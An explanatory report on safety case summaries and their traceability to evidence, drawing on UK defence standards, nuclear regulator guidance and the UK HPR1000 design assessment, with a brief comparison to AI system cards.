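# Safety case summaries and their traceability to the underlying evidence

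## What a safety case is and why people read a summary instead

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Organisations prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore platforms, partly for their own use and partly to satisfy a regulator. A full case usually runs to many documents, and most of the people who base decisions on it read only a summary. Whether they can rely on that summary depends on its traceability. A reader should be able to trace any sentence in it to the exact test, calculation or record that supports it, and any record to every sentence that depends on it.

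Safety cases spread after accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) recounts how regulators moved away from prescriptive rules and made operators argue for the safety of their own systems. Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, notes that nothing is absolutely safe, so the case has to show that the risk is acceptable by some stated standard. The case also has to specify the setting, because nothing is safe in every setting. Kelly gives the example of an ordinary house brick, which no one can show to be safe without saying how it will be used.

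### Claims, arguments and evidence

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) look for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. *Safety cases*, the ONR guide they work from, defines a claim as an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that nuclear fuel will contain its fission products during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence is the facts that substantiate the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, together with its assumptions and limits.

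An air receiver, the steel tank that stores compressed air in a garage or factory, is a simple example of how a safety case works. A tank that bursts can kill people nearby. *Introduction to pressure equipment*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists precautions that include setting safety valves correctly, allowing for the age of the equipment and recording inspection results. HSE's *Written schemes of examination* (2012) sets out a legal duty that comes close to requiring a small safety case, because owners of pressure systems must demonstrate that they know the safe operating limits and that the system is safe within them.

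Suppose, then, that the owner of an imaginary receiver wants to run it at up to 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The owner makes two claims. The strength claim is that the tank can hold air at 10 bar. The valve claim is that the safety valve will open before the pressure passes what the tank can hold. Three test records lie in the filing cabinet:

- a pressure test from when the tank was new, in which it held water at 15 bar without leaking or changing shape
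- a wall survey from last month, in which an inspector with an ultrasonic gauge found 3.0 mm of steel at the thinnest point
- a valve test from the same week, in which the valve opened at 9.8 bar

The records settle nothing by themselves. The pressure test is good evidence about a new tank, but this one has rusted since. To get from 3.0 mm of steel to a safe pressure, an engineer needs a calculation. For a thin cylinder, leaving aside the allowance for welds, the safe pressure p is

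p = 2σt / D

where σ is the stress the steel may safely carry, t the wall thickness and D the diameter. With σ at 120 newtons per square millimetre and a diameter of 600 mm, a 3.0 mm wall gives 1.2 newtons per square millimetre, or 12 bar. The tank can therefore hold 10 bar with some margin, and a valve that opens at 9.8 bar opens in time. This is the argument. It also carries assumptions that none of the three records contains: that the gauge read true, and that rust will not eat through the margin before the next survey.

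Kelly holds that a safety argument is useless without evidence to support it, as is evidence without an argument to explain it. In the safety cases he had reviewed, people tended to neglect the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of failure analysis and left the reader to guess how it related to the safety objectives. He adds that a document with "Safety Case" on its cover is not a safety case if it contains no compelling argument.

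People often use "safety case" for both the argument and the document that summarises it, which causes confusion. The UK Ministry of Defence separates the two in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its online guidance for teams that buy and support military equipment. Following the Ministry's Defence Standard 00-56, the guidance defines the safety case as the argument with all its evidence, and the safety case report as a document that summarises both at a particular date. In this report, "the body" means everything a summary covers, including the full argument, analyses, test results and records. The body is large for a military project. The Ministry's list of what belongs in it has 22 entries, including the hazard log, minutes of safety committee meetings, trial results, incident reports, audit reports and records of safety advice. Teams need not store all of this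 in one place, but they should preserve it in a traceable way.

### The layers of documents

Operators of large systems arrange these documents in layers. In ONR's typical hierarchy for a nuclear site, an overall safety report sits at the top, followed by reports on particular facilities and topics. The bottom layer holds analysis reports, experimental data and the records of operation, maintenance and training. ONR does not require this arrangement, but it expects the top report to make sense to someone who reads nothing else and to link clearly to the other documents. Defence practice adds an executive summary above the report for the person who approves it. The receiver's paperwork would fit in one folder, but it has the same layers.

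| Layer | What it holds | For the air receiver | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision summary, a page or two | The conclusion and the main reasons for it | "Safe to run at up to 10 bar", with the two claims | The person who approves |
| Head report | Claims, main arguments, hazards and remaining risk | A few pages on the tank and its valve | Managers, regulators |
| Detailed analyses | Calculations and studies of possible faults | The calculation that gives 12 bar | Specialists, independent assessors, regulators' technical staff |
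| Records and test data | Measurements, certificates, logs | Pressure test, wall survey, valve test | The engineers who wrote the analyses, auditors |

Length is the obvious reason people make decisions from the head document rather than the full safety case. A safety case for low-risk equipment may be only a few pages long, according to ASEMS, but one required for a nuclear licence is far longer. No senior manager reads a nuclear safety case in full, and regulators do not want all of its detail moved into the head document. ONR treats too much detail there as a symptom of a poor case and calls the fault "poor summarising". It also reprints a list of common failings from the 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft. The first failing listed is bureaucratic length, with some safety cases padded to give the report a "thud factor".

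Organisations also assign technical review and final approval to different people. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, describes guidance for British defence software projects. Under this guidance, independent safety advisers and other experts can judge whether the evidence is technically sufficient, but management, relying on their reading of the evidence, makes the final decision on whether the safety argument is acceptable. Managers may let development proceed, require extra safety work as it proceeds, send part of the work back, or abandon the current plan. They may face this decision several times in one project, each time a new safety case report arrives.

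Under ASEMS, formal approval also applies to a summary. Nobody can approve, accept, endorse or authorise the body of evidence itself, only the report that summarises it at a particular time. This is reasonable, because the evidence keeps growing and a signature needs a fixed text. A reviewer who "agrees" a report, in the Ministry's vocabulary, vouches that it fairly represents the situation only within the scope of that reviewer's own knowledge.

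Regulators are a partial exception. According to the same guidance, a regulator needs considerably more technical detail than an approver, with references to the low-level documents. A good inspector will follow some of those references, but few other readers will. If the one-page summary for the air receiver leaves out the assumption about rust, the owner who signs it will probably never learn that the argument depends on it.

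### Tracing down and tracing up

Trace links connect the layers. A trace link is a recorded reference from a statement in one document to the exact item in another that supports or contradicts it, such as "See the wall survey of 3 May, reading 14." "Tests confirm the tank's condition" does not qualify, because a reader cannot tell which tests it means.

Downward tracing starts from a claim in the summary and follows the links to its evidence. Suppose the person typing the owner's page adds, in good faith, that the receiver is also safe to use outdoors. A reader who traces that claim down finds no evidence, because nobody has examined how rain would affect the rust or how frost would affect the valve. Starting from the records would never expose the problem, since no record leads to the claim. Downward tracing also catches claims whose evidence is weaker than the wording suggests.

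Upward tracing starts from a piece of evidence and finds every claim that it affects. Suppose the laboratory that calibrates the inspector's gauge writes to say that the gauge has been reading 1.0 mm too high. Someone who traces the strength claim down to the wall survey will see 3.0 mm, check the arithmetic and miss the problem, because no claim refers to the letter. Someone who starts from the letter will find that the thinnest steel is really 2.0 mm, so the formula gives 8 bar and the strength claim is false. The valve claim is also false, although nothing is wrong with the valve or its test, because the valve opens at 9.8 bar and would now need to open by 8 bar.

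Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* sets out a procedure for maintaining a safety case and applies it to the safety argument for a computer-based reactor control system. One claim, that the system responds in under 5 seconds, is supported by a test and by an analysis of the program code that puts the worst case at 2.7 seconds. After the safety case has been accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the software tool that produced the analysis. The engineers trace the effect upwards, from the analysis results to the 2.7-second claim and then to the 5-second claim. The test still supports the 5-second claim with a margin, so they could accept a weaker argument. Kelly and McDermid think it more effective to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool and then repair the argument from the top down, restating any claim that has changed. If the new worst case were 2.9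 seconds, for example, they would have to replace the 2.7-second claim. A summary that gave only the 5-second figure could remain unchanged throughout. One that cited agreement between the analysis and the test would be wrong until the rerun was complete, and its author would find this out only by tracing the flaw upwards.

The procedure deliberately marks every claim that a change might affect. An engineer then decides which ones it does affect, preferably writing down the reasons for leaving the others alone. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that pieces of evidence can depend on one another in ways that the diagram of the argument does not record, so the procedure can miss claims that a change affects. For example, a study of how components fail may supply the numbers for a later study of how the whole system fails. The receiver has a similar dependency. An author could easily list the valve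 test as the only evidence for the valve claim, forgetting that "what the tank can hold" comes from the wall survey. An upward trace from the gauge letter would then stop at the strength claim and miss the more dangerous error.

Changes to the equipment need the same treatment as changes to the evidence. HSE describes a factory where an alteration to some pipework let salty water into a steam boiler. Scale built up, the furnace overheated and collapsed, and the explosion threw the boiler into an electrical substation hundreds of feet away. HSE's lesson is about managing maintenance and informing staff. Paperwork alone would not have prevented the accident, but it would still have been right to ask which safety claims assumed clean water.

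Software engineers have long traced requirements in both directions. NASA's software engineering handbook includes a requirement, *SWE-052*, that project managers maintain two-way links between requirements, hazards, designs, code and tests. Tracing down reveals requirements that nobody has built or tested. Tracing up leads from a failed test to the requirement in question, and it also reveals "orphans", items in the design or code that have no corresponding requirement. NASA does not treat an orphan as an error in itself; the team discusses whether the item is necessary and, if it is, adds the missing requirement. The handbook covers software requirements rather than safety arguments, but the idea carries over well. In a safety case, an orphan is a test result that is not linked to any claim. It may be irrelevant, or it may be counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a claim,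 and a reader who only works down from the summary will not find it.

### The same problem in AI

Developers of AI systems now publish documents that play the same role as the head report and the decision summary in engineering. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards, while a risk report gives the developer's argument for how large the risks from its models are. The public reads these documents, but the developer holds the test transcripts, the logs, the internal analyses and the results that were left out. A nuclear inspector who doubts a sentence can ask the operator for the record behind it, but members of the public usually can't do the same with a system card. If a later result inside the company undermines a sentence in the card, only the company can trace the result to that sentence.

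## What British defence standards require of a safety case report

When Britain's Ministry of Defence buys a ship, a vehicle or a piece of software, it often judges the purchase's safety from a summary, while the contractor keeps most of the evidence. Unlike a member of the public reading a system card, the Ministry can write into the contract what the summary must contain and who may see the records behind it. Its terms are in *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which engineers usually call Defence Standard 00-56. Part 1 sets out the requirements on contractors, and Part 2, which has the same title and date, gives guidance on how to meet them.

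In Issue 2 of the standard (1996), the Ministry prescribed much of the method that contractors had to use. By Issue 4 (2007), it was setting goals and leaving contractors to argue that they had met them. In Issue 8 of Part 1, dated 14 October 2023, the Ministry changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. Even so, the standard binds a contractor only when a contract cites it, and the Ministry can agree to drop or alter particular clauses, which it calls tailoring. A table in Part 2 labels some clauses "mandatory", but this means only that a project needs a robust reason to depart from them.

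### From the information set to the command summary

The widest layer in the standard is the information set, which is everything from the design and analysis of a system that bears on safety. It usually consists of many documents, databases and spreadsheets. Part 1 requires it to be complete enough for someone to review and repeat all the safety-relevant design and analysis work. The safety case is a subset of the information set, so a fact can be in the information set but not in the safety case. For example, the safety case may omit a component's failure mode if the contractor does not know enough about how the buyer will use the component to say what harm would follow.

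In Part 2 the Ministry of Defence uses a ship's winch to explain how the summaries fit together. The manufacturer, which sells the winch off the shelf, knows that it can trap a sailor's hands, that its mechanism can lock or stick, and how much weight it can lift. The manufacturer does not know whether the navy will use the winch to pass stores between ships or to lower a lifeboat, so it cannot estimate the risk to life. Instead it writes an information set safety summary, which gives the next firm the technical facts without judging whether the winch is safe. The firm that builds the lifeboat system uses those facts, perhaps decides that the winch needs a guard, and writes a safety case report for the whole system. The ship's commanding officer gets a command summary that draws on the report.

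| Document | Main readers | What Part 2 expects it to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Information set safety summary | Firms that build the item into something larger, and operators | Hazards and failure modes, assumptions, limits, unusual features, functions that nobody yet uses |
| Safety case report | The officials accountable for the purchase | Hazards, justified assumptions, limits, the main argument, references to the evidence, the search for counter-evidence |
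| Command summary | The commanding officer or manager in charge of use | Operating limits, assumptions, unusual features, main risks in service, emergency responses |

The information set safety summary is in some respects fuller than the safety case report. Annex E of Part 2 lists its contents, which include hazards that the contractor has rated as low risk and left out of the report, and functions of the equipment that its present users leave unused. The unused functions matter because a later buyer may switch them on. The annex also calls for a safety justification that is succinct but highlights every safety property in the information set, which is difficult for a large system.

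Annex D describes the command summary as a stand-alone document. Commanding officers need not receive the full safety case or even the safety case report, since they should not need to know everything in them. The command summary should still record all the assumptions in the safety case. Under this guidance, the page signed by the owner of the air receiver in the earlier example would have included the assumption about rust. The summary should also name any uses that it deliberately leaves out. For a warship, though, a complete list of assumptions could be longer than the rest of the document, and the annex gives no advice on which ones to put first.

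The annex does not call for the command summary to cite the safety case report or mention counter-evidence. An officer who doubts a statement in the summary has no reference to follow and may not have a copy of the report.

### What clause 10.3.2 requires

The main rule on traceability from a summary is clause 10.3.2 of Part 1. In it, the Ministry of Defence requires a safety case report to set out the main parts of the argument and its evidence, "or counter-evidence where it has been identified", so that a reader could, in principle, reach "the complete safety case, starting from the report".

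The words "starting from the report" make this a rule about downward tracing, so the report itself has to lead the reader to the evidence, however well the contractor has organised it elsewhere. "Complete" extends the rule beyond the few test results that the report mentions. Under Annex H of Part 2, the report should give the main argument, with references that let a reader trace all the evidence and detailed arguments behind the conclusions. In the lifeboat report, "Trials show that the brake is reliable" would fall short, but "The brake held a fully loaded boat (trial report 12, runs 1 to 60)" would be enough if someone can get hold of trial report 12.

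Counter-evidence needs its own mention because a safety case, by definition, contains the evidence that supports the claim of safety. A trial in which the brake slipped would belong in the information set, but a contractor could argue with some justification that it did not belong in the safety case. Someone who read the complete safety case might then never learn of the trial.

However, the clause is poorly drafted, because the "or", read literally, would let a contractor provide a route to the safety case but not to the counter-evidence. The Ministry probably did not intend this, since under Annex H the report should include evidence that someone has challenged its justification, including a search for possible counter-evidence and an account of how the contractor dealt with it. But Annex H is guidance, and a contract would enforce the clause.

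### Looking for counter-evidence

In clause 9.10.2, the Ministry of Defence requires engineering work that is capable of detecting counter-evidence. Otherwise, contractors could avoid the duty to disclose counter-evidence "where it has been identified" by not looking for any. The contractor's safety management plan must also name the most effective methods for showing that the system meets its requirements or for providing evidence that it does not. If the lifeboat's winch will serve in the Arctic, for example, testing the brake only in a heated shed would not satisfy the clause, because even genuine tests there could not reveal a brake that slips in the cold.

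Counter-evidence can also come from incidents, accidents and changes in the operating environment. A note to the clause warns that if counter-evidence first appears through an accident in service, the earlier engineering may not have been good enough.

The Ministry's procedure for its own project teams is SMP12, the online ASEMS guidance that supplied the definitions in the previous section. It is more demanding than clause 9.10.2, which requires contractors to do work that could find a problem. Teams following SMP12 have to look for problems by challenging the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, they should question the validity of the whole safety case, reassess the system and, in a serious case, take it out of service.

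Clause 9.4.1 also requires records that link each safety requirement to its source, such as a hazard or a clause in a law, and that are traceable in both directions. The Ministry notes that without such records, nobody can understand how the results of low-level work help to show that a system meets its requirements. The records can also expose gaps. A requirement with no hazard behind it resembles the orphans in NASA's software handbook, and the Ministry considers it a possible sign that the hazard analysis has missed something.

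These two-way links are all within the body of the safety case. An engineer who learns that the brake has slipped can trace the result up to the requirement that the brake hold, and from there to the hazard of a falling boat. The standard does not require a link from the hazard to the sentences about the brake in the safety case report and the command summary, so finding those sentences depends on somebody remembering them.

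### Shortfalls, limits and updates

If the evidence is incomplete but the Ministry of Defence still wants to use the equipment, clause 10.3.3 requires the report to give the rationale for operating the system and the ways of reducing the remaining risk. A contractor who has no rationale should raise the matter with the Ministry, so that the people accountable can deal with it. Clause 10.3.4 requires the report to state its assumptions and the limits on safe use. Both clauses are mandatory in the Ministry's tailoring table.

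Annex H adds that each limit should come with the effect on safety if users do not observe it. For example, a summary that says "Do not lower the boat below −10 °C" should add that the brake may slip in colder conditions and drop the boat. Military users sometimes have to break limits, and the instruction alone would be of little help to a captain deciding whether to lower the boat from a burning ship in such cold.

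Clause 11.4.3 requires the contractor to review and update the safety case and its report after a change so that they remain valid. Clause 11.4.2 requires the same for the information set and its summary. According to a later note, the safety case, the report and any command summary should in theory be amended at once, but in practice someone has to judge whether a change justifies the expense of new paperwork, knowing that an outdated argument may give a wrong estimate of the risk. Under Annex D, the command summary needs updating whenever the contractor reissues the report, so the commanding officer's copy stays the same if the contractor decides that a change is too small to justify a new report.

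The Ministry's own documents show how easily this happens. The version of SMP12 that took effect in July 2024 quotes a definition of the safety case report from Defence Standard 00-56, in which the report documents progress against the "Safety Programme". Issue 8 of the standard, which is nine months older, refers to the safety management plan instead. The difference is harmless, but it is the kind that arises when one document quotes another and only one of them changes.

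### Machine learning

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement, such as stopping a winch when the load is too heavy. A machine-learning system has no such lines because it learns its behaviour from data and stores it across many numbers. The Ministry of Defence accepts in its notes to clauses 9.3 and 9.4 that requirements may not be traceable to the implementation of these systems. The contractor must then preserve the intent of the requirement, record the approach in the safety management plan, and provide another argument that the system meets the requirement. Otherwise the hazard log, the running record of hazards and what the project is doing about them, loses its validity.

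This concession covers only the link from a requirement to the part of the software that carries it out. Clause 10.3.2 has no exception for machine learning, and the link from a sentence in the report to the test that supports it is no harder to record for a neural network than for a winch.

According to other notes, large and fast-changing data sets make it hard to keep the information set accessible, so the contractor and the Ministry need to agree early on how they will do it. The notes also cover autonomous systems, which may behave in unexpected ways by design. Each time this happens, somebody has to work out whether the behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence. Where a system receives uncertain data from another system that uses AI, the Ministry expects to rely more heavily on the command summary. This reliance is awkward because the command summary is the document that isn't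 required to link to the evidence.

### The executive summary in SMP12

SMP12 also contains a template for the safety case report. According to ASEMS, the person who approves a report needs a concise executive summary that illustrates "the strength and completeness of the arguments used" and explains why the system is safe. In the template, the summary should still enable the duty holder, the person legally accountable for operating the system safely, to assure stakeholders that the duty holder is content with the progress of the work and that the system has met or will meet its safety requirements. The summary does this by confirming that work on the safety case is going satisfactorily and that the other stakeholders have acknowledged their responsibilities, and by "recommending or otherwise" that the project move to its next stage.

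Only the words "or otherwise" allow for bad news, but the procedure is much more balanced elsewhere. It treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case, which the report must then state clearly. The body of the report should describe any counter-evidence that may invalidate the case and what the team has done about it. If the project has an independent safety auditor, the auditor's report goes in too. Project teams must also record how they considered specialist advice and justify any rejection of it with clear evidence.

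None of the template's questions for the executive summary is about evidence against the system. An author could therefore follow the template faithfully, report two brake failures in the section on safety requirements, and write an executive summary that contains only assurances. Every statement in the summary could be true, yet a senior officer who read only that page would learn that the work was on track without learning of the brake failures.

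The template is also looser than clause 10.3.2 about references. It calls for a list of key reference documents near the end of the report, with the hazard log sheets, calculations and analyses in appendices. Such a list does not link individual sentences to specific results, so an author has to do more than fill in the template to satisfy the clause.

### The air safety case manual

A separate regulator within the Ministry, the Military Aviation Authority, oversees military aircraft. Its *RA1205* requires a robust safety case for every air system on the UK military register or intended for it, and its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* gives guidance on writing one. In military aviation, only the case for the whole air system counts as a safety case. Contractors who supply an engine or a radar write "safety assessments" that support it.

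The manual came about because the Military Aviation Authority had found that safety cases were all too often just a store of evidence, with nothing linking the evidence to the argument or to the claim of safety. It relates this to criticisms in the Nimrod inquiry. Even if a store contained everything a reader could need, the reader could not tell which documents mattered to which claims without those links.

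The manual compares a safety case to a legal defence. A defence lawyer builds an argument from the evidence and summarises it for the jury. Evidence alone will not persuade the jurors, and the argument fails if cross-examination shows that the evidence does not support it. Unlike a defendant, an aircraft is not presumed innocent, so its safety case has to prove that it is safe. The manual does not discuss another difference, which is that a court has an opposing lawyer who has read the same papers and has every reason to find the weak point in the summary. Safety cases have regulators and sometimes independent auditors, but nobody whose whole job is to argue the other side.

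The manual formally defines the safety case report as a document that captures the key components of the safety case at a particular time and summarises the evidence clearly and concisely. The definition does not mention references. Only a later chapter, following Kelly, adds that the report references all the supporting documentation. A contractor who worked from the definition alone could miss this point, on which clause 10.3.2 depends.

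The manual warns that readers of a long argument in ordinary prose can get lost among the cross-references or end up asking "so what?". A table with separate columns for claim, argument and evidence makes it clear which is which. The Authority provides no template because it does not want people to fill one in with little critical thought. Even a report with a reference after every sentence can be impossible to follow if the author never explains why each cited document supports the claim.

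### Gaps in the rules

Clause 10.3.2 gives a reader a route to the safety case, but the case may belong to someone else. Part 1 notes twice that the contractor might not have to deliver the full safety case. If the Ministry of Defence later wants a different firm to look after the equipment, the contract must explicitly provide for handing over the safety case. Until it is handed over, the references in the report may point to a filing system on the contractor's premises.

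The contractor must make the information set visible to the project's safety committee and give an independent safety auditor reasonable access to it, if the Ministry has appointed one. Part 2 extends reasonable access to anyone whom the safety management plan identifies as having a legitimate need for safety purposes. If something like a foreign export control blocks the auditor's access, the contractor must tell the Ministry as early as possible, and a non-disclosure agreement may solve the problem. Access therefore depends largely on whom the plan identifies, so even good links to the evidence may be useless to an officer at sea, or to an outside engineer who has read the report and thinks it is wrong.

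The phrase "in principle" weakens the clause further. Part 1 sets no time limit for a reader to get from the report to the evidence, and it does not require anyone to try. A reference to a four-thousand-page archive might satisfy the wording. The rule on the information set is firmer, because an engineer can test whether the records are good enough to repeat an analysis by repeating it. Oddly, Part 2 labels clause 10.3.2, the central rule on traceability, only "partially tailorable", whereas the clauses on shortfalls, assumptions and command summaries are mandatory. It explains that the Ministry may hire a third party to do the work, so the label is not permission to leave the links out.

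The most serious gap would remain even if every link worked, because a report can cite the right evidence and still omit failures. Suppose the lifeboat contractor lowers a full boat sixty times and the brake slips twice, both times below −10 °C. The safety case report states, "Trials show that the brake holds a fully loaded boat," and gives the number of the trial report. The command summary shortens this to "The brake holds at full load."

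Anyone with access can follow the reference and find the two slips, so the contractor has provided the route that clause 10.3.2 requires. But the sentence is stronger than the evidence. The clauses on counter-evidence and limits should prevent this, but only if the contractor attributes the slips to the brake. If its engineers have put them down to ice on the test rig, they may honestly believe that there is no counter-evidence to report. Part 1 requires the arguments and evidence in the safety case to be sound and trustworthy, but it has no matching rule that a sentence in the report must be no stronger than the evidence behind it.

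SMP12 comes closest to such a rule, because reviewers who "agree" a report vouch for its fairness. For the brake, this protection works only if one of the signatories has opened the trial report, read as far as the cold-weather runs and doubted the explanation about the ice. The commanding officer depends on that signatory, because the officer's summary contains no reference to the trial.

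## The golden thread in nuclear safety cases

In Britain's nuclear industry, an operator writes and owns its safety case, but inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can ask for the documents behind any statement in it, and they do read the trial reports. They look for a route from each statement to its evidence, called a "trail" in ONR's main guidance and a "golden thread" in some of its other documents. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Cross-cutting Topics for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) records one such check in enough detail to show where inspectors could follow that route and where they could not.

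### What inspectors look for

Condition 23 of the standard nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Inspectors interpret "adequate" with the help of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles and more detailed guides. The definitions of claim, argument and evidence given earlier come from the guide on safety cases, NS-TAST-GD-001, dated June 2026.

The guide is advice to inspectors. In it, ONR prescribes no format, terminology or notation, and tells inspectors not to insist on any. An operator may present its reasoning as a diagram, a table or prose, provided that logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. Clause 10.3.2 of Defence Standard 00-56 is formally stricter because it can be enforced through a contract. But a nuclear inspector who cannot trace the safety case's claims to the evidence can judge the case inadequate, and an operator without an adequate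 case does not comply with its licence.

The overall safety report has to make sense on its own and also lead into the rest of the case, and these aims conflict. A report that makes sense alone has to repeat material from the documents below it, and any repeated figure can stop matching its source. A report made up mostly of references would avoid that problem but give a manager very little information. ONR compromises by leaving the evidence in lower documents and expecting references to be "clearly identified and easily available". This is a firmer standard than the Ministry of Defence's, which is a route that a reader could follow "in principle".

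Specialists often start instead with the fault schedule, a table of the faults that the safety case considers. *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), ONR's technical guidance on assessing new reactor designs, explains that the schedule lists each fault's expected frequency, its consequences if nothing protected against it, and the safety measures that protect against it. ONR regards the schedule as a vital part of any safety case, and often the place where an operator or safety specialist enters the detailed analysis. The schedule is also a summary, but filling in a row for every fault leaves an author less room to generalise than writing one paragraph about all of them.

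### Symptoms of a poor safety case

ONR expects a safety case to have nine qualities, and for each one it lists symptoms it has seen in poor cases. One symptom is excessive detail in the head document, the "poor summarising" mentioned earlier. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the guide that applied until June 2026, attributed this to repetition and a "cut and paste" approach, in which authors copy material into the head document instead of referring to it. Readers then struggle to find the significant claims.

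Another symptom is an audit trail that is hard to understand, ambiguous or inconsistent. Suppose an overall safety report allows a pump 30 seconds to start, but the analysis it cites assumes 20. The reader can follow the reference but cannot tell which figure the argument depends on. In the 2022 guide, ONR linked such problems to large safety cases whose documents are reviewed and approved one at a time, on the assumption that the whole is sound if each part has been approved.

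The "good news culture" is harder to detect. Authors assume from the start that the plant is safe, and they obscure difficulties, play them down or argue them away. They may also leave a shortfall they could readily fix to an action plan with uncertain dates. Several of the Nimrod lessons that ONR reprints in an appendix describe the same habit. Following the links will not necessarily expose it, because each reassuring sentence may lead to a genuine test, so an inspector also has to ask which results the authors left unlinked.

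### What changed in 2026

ONR rewrote its guidance after an independent taskforce, commissioned by the Prime Minister, called for a "fundamental reset" of safety case development. ONR said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wanted safety cases to be practical documents that operators use, rather than ones produced mainly to satisfy a regulatory process. The new guide merges two older ones. According to its revision note, ONR cut repetition and added guidance on artificial intelligence, but did not otherwise fundamentally change the standards it expects.

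However, some of the cuts removed wording about summaries. The 2022 guide quoted ONR's 2014 principles, which said that a safety case should clearly identify potential weaknesses, "eg in the summary or main conclusions". The new guide still calls for authors to identify weaknesses openly, but does not specify where. ONR also used to describe an audit trail "from the head document" to the key information. It now describes a trail through claims, arguments and evidence, without specifying where the reader starts.

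The principles are changing in the same direction. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the trail from claims through arguments to evidence and the call for a balanced view of what the operator knows. But its section on safety cases no longer suggests putting weaknesses in the summary, and it omits the 2014 warning that an unbalanced case can mislead people who use it to make decisions. An inspector could still object to an overall report that hid a weakness, since the whole case is supposed to be balanced, but would have to infer the rule instead of quoting it. The consultation closed in September, and ONR planned to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

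The June guide adds guidance on artificial intelligence. A safety case should be transparent about where and how its authors used AI, for example to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis. The operator should also oversee this use closely enough to be sure that the material suits its purpose. The draft principles, by contrast, call for disclosure only where AI has "a substantial influence over content or analysis".

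An executive summary drafted by AI would be a borderline case under that wording, because the AI would have chosen what to leave out even if every fact came from a document that an engineer wrote. The operator would have to disclose the use of AI under the guide, but could argue under the draft that its influence was not substantial. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) briefly acknowledged using AI, with human oversight, to improve the drafting of the principles, but did not identify the passages. This breaks no rule, since the principles are not a safety case, but readers of a safety case with so little disclosure would not learn "where and how" AI was used.

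### Two meanings of "golden thread"

The phrase "golden thread" comes from ONR's more specialised documents and does not appear in the June 2026 guide or in the draft principles on safety cases. *Civil Engineering* (2020), an annex for inspectors who assess the design of structures, has a section called "golden thread", which ONR placed among the key principles for assessing a civil engineering safety case.

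The 2022 reactor assessment uses "golden thread" in two ways. In one passage it means the familiar trail from claims to evidence, and in another it means the link from the safety analysis to the plant's design and the measures that control its operation.

A safety case could have one thread without the other. Suppose an analysis shows that a wall must be 1.2 metres thick to protect workers from radiation. Someone who doubts that workers are safe needs the first thread, which leads to the analysis. The builder needs the second, which carries the figure into the drawings. If the second thread breaks, the wall may be too thin even though the analysis is correct. The reactor assessment covered both threads but tested the second in the most detail.

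### The UK HPR1000 check

The UK HPR1000 is a pressurised water reactor that China General Nuclear (CGN), the French company EDF and a third partner proposed for Britain. From 2017, ONR examined it under generic design assessment, in which regulators study a design before anyone is licensed to build it. The assessment covered the claims first, then the arguments, then the evidence. Its top-level document was the Pre-Construction Safety Report.

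The golden thread was weak when the evidence step began. Inspectors assessed the safety case against 18 criteria and found that most chapters of the report did not present a clear trail from claims to evidence. The developers retrained their authors, brought in British suppliers and hired a British contractor to check a new draft independently. Most of ONR's inspectors later reported improvements.

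A second weakness was how CGN managed requirements. It relied on its design process and databases, but a review commissioned by the developers found that these did not allow a requirement to be traced both forwards and backwards through its life. The developers responded by giving requirements unique codes. In RIS-FFR-07-M41, for example, "RIS" is the safety injection system, "FFR" means a requirement arising from a fault, "07" is a serial number and "M41" gives the control mode. An engineer who finds the code in one document can search for it in others. ONR accepted the idea but noted that it would be a heavy administrative burden and could introduce errors.

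The developers added the codes late and to only part of the safety case. ONR and the developers agreed on ten examples, and the inspector tried to trace the requirements in each. The inspector checked whether the links worked, not whether the requirements were technically right.

The first example included the accumulators, tanks of pressurised water that empty into the reactor's cooling circuit if its pressure falls. The claim was that the accumulators would inject their water when needed, and its code was RIS-FFR-02. The inspector found the code in the fault schedule, in the report on the injection system's safety functions, and in the documents for testing and commissioning. To that extent the thread held, but there were several problems:

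- The code covered more than one function, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat, and someone had wrongly listed filtration under it. When the inspector pointed out the ambiguity, the developers removed it but also deleted heat removal, which other reports still mentioned.
- The commissioning programme listed tests against the code. Because the code covered several functions, a reader could not tell which function each test would confirm.
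- The analysis cited as the source did not give the required values, such as the volume or pressure of the accumulators, and it did not use the code.
- Other performance requirements came from the reference plant, Fangchenggang Unit 3 in China. The developers had not submitted the reports that justified them.

An engineer who reran the analysis and found that the accumulators had to be larger could therefore not use it to trace the change back to the fault schedule or the tests. Downward tracing mostly succeeded, but upward tracing failed.

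The shielding of the fuel building gave a simpler example. The inspector followed references from three civil engineering documents, including the one that justifies the design, to a shielding report that gave the wall thicknesses. But the shielding report contained no codes and did not mention the civil engineering documents. If a physicist corrected a thickness in it, the report would not show which structural documents needed to change.

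Tracing could work in both directions. For the failure of high-energy pipes in the fuel building, the hazard analysis and the schedule used the same codes, and further codes led on to the report showing that the concrete barriers would withstand the load. The results for six of the ten examples were:

| Requirement | From the engineering documents to the source | From the source back |
|---|---|---|
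| Accumulator injection | Yes, but key values were missing | No |
| Radiation shielding | Yes, through ordinary references | No |
| Failure of high-energy pipes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft impact | Yes | From only one of two source reports |
| Heat and pressure in the spent fuel pool | Only with a special route map | No |
| Human actions in safety injection | No specific requirement to trace | No specific requirement to trace |

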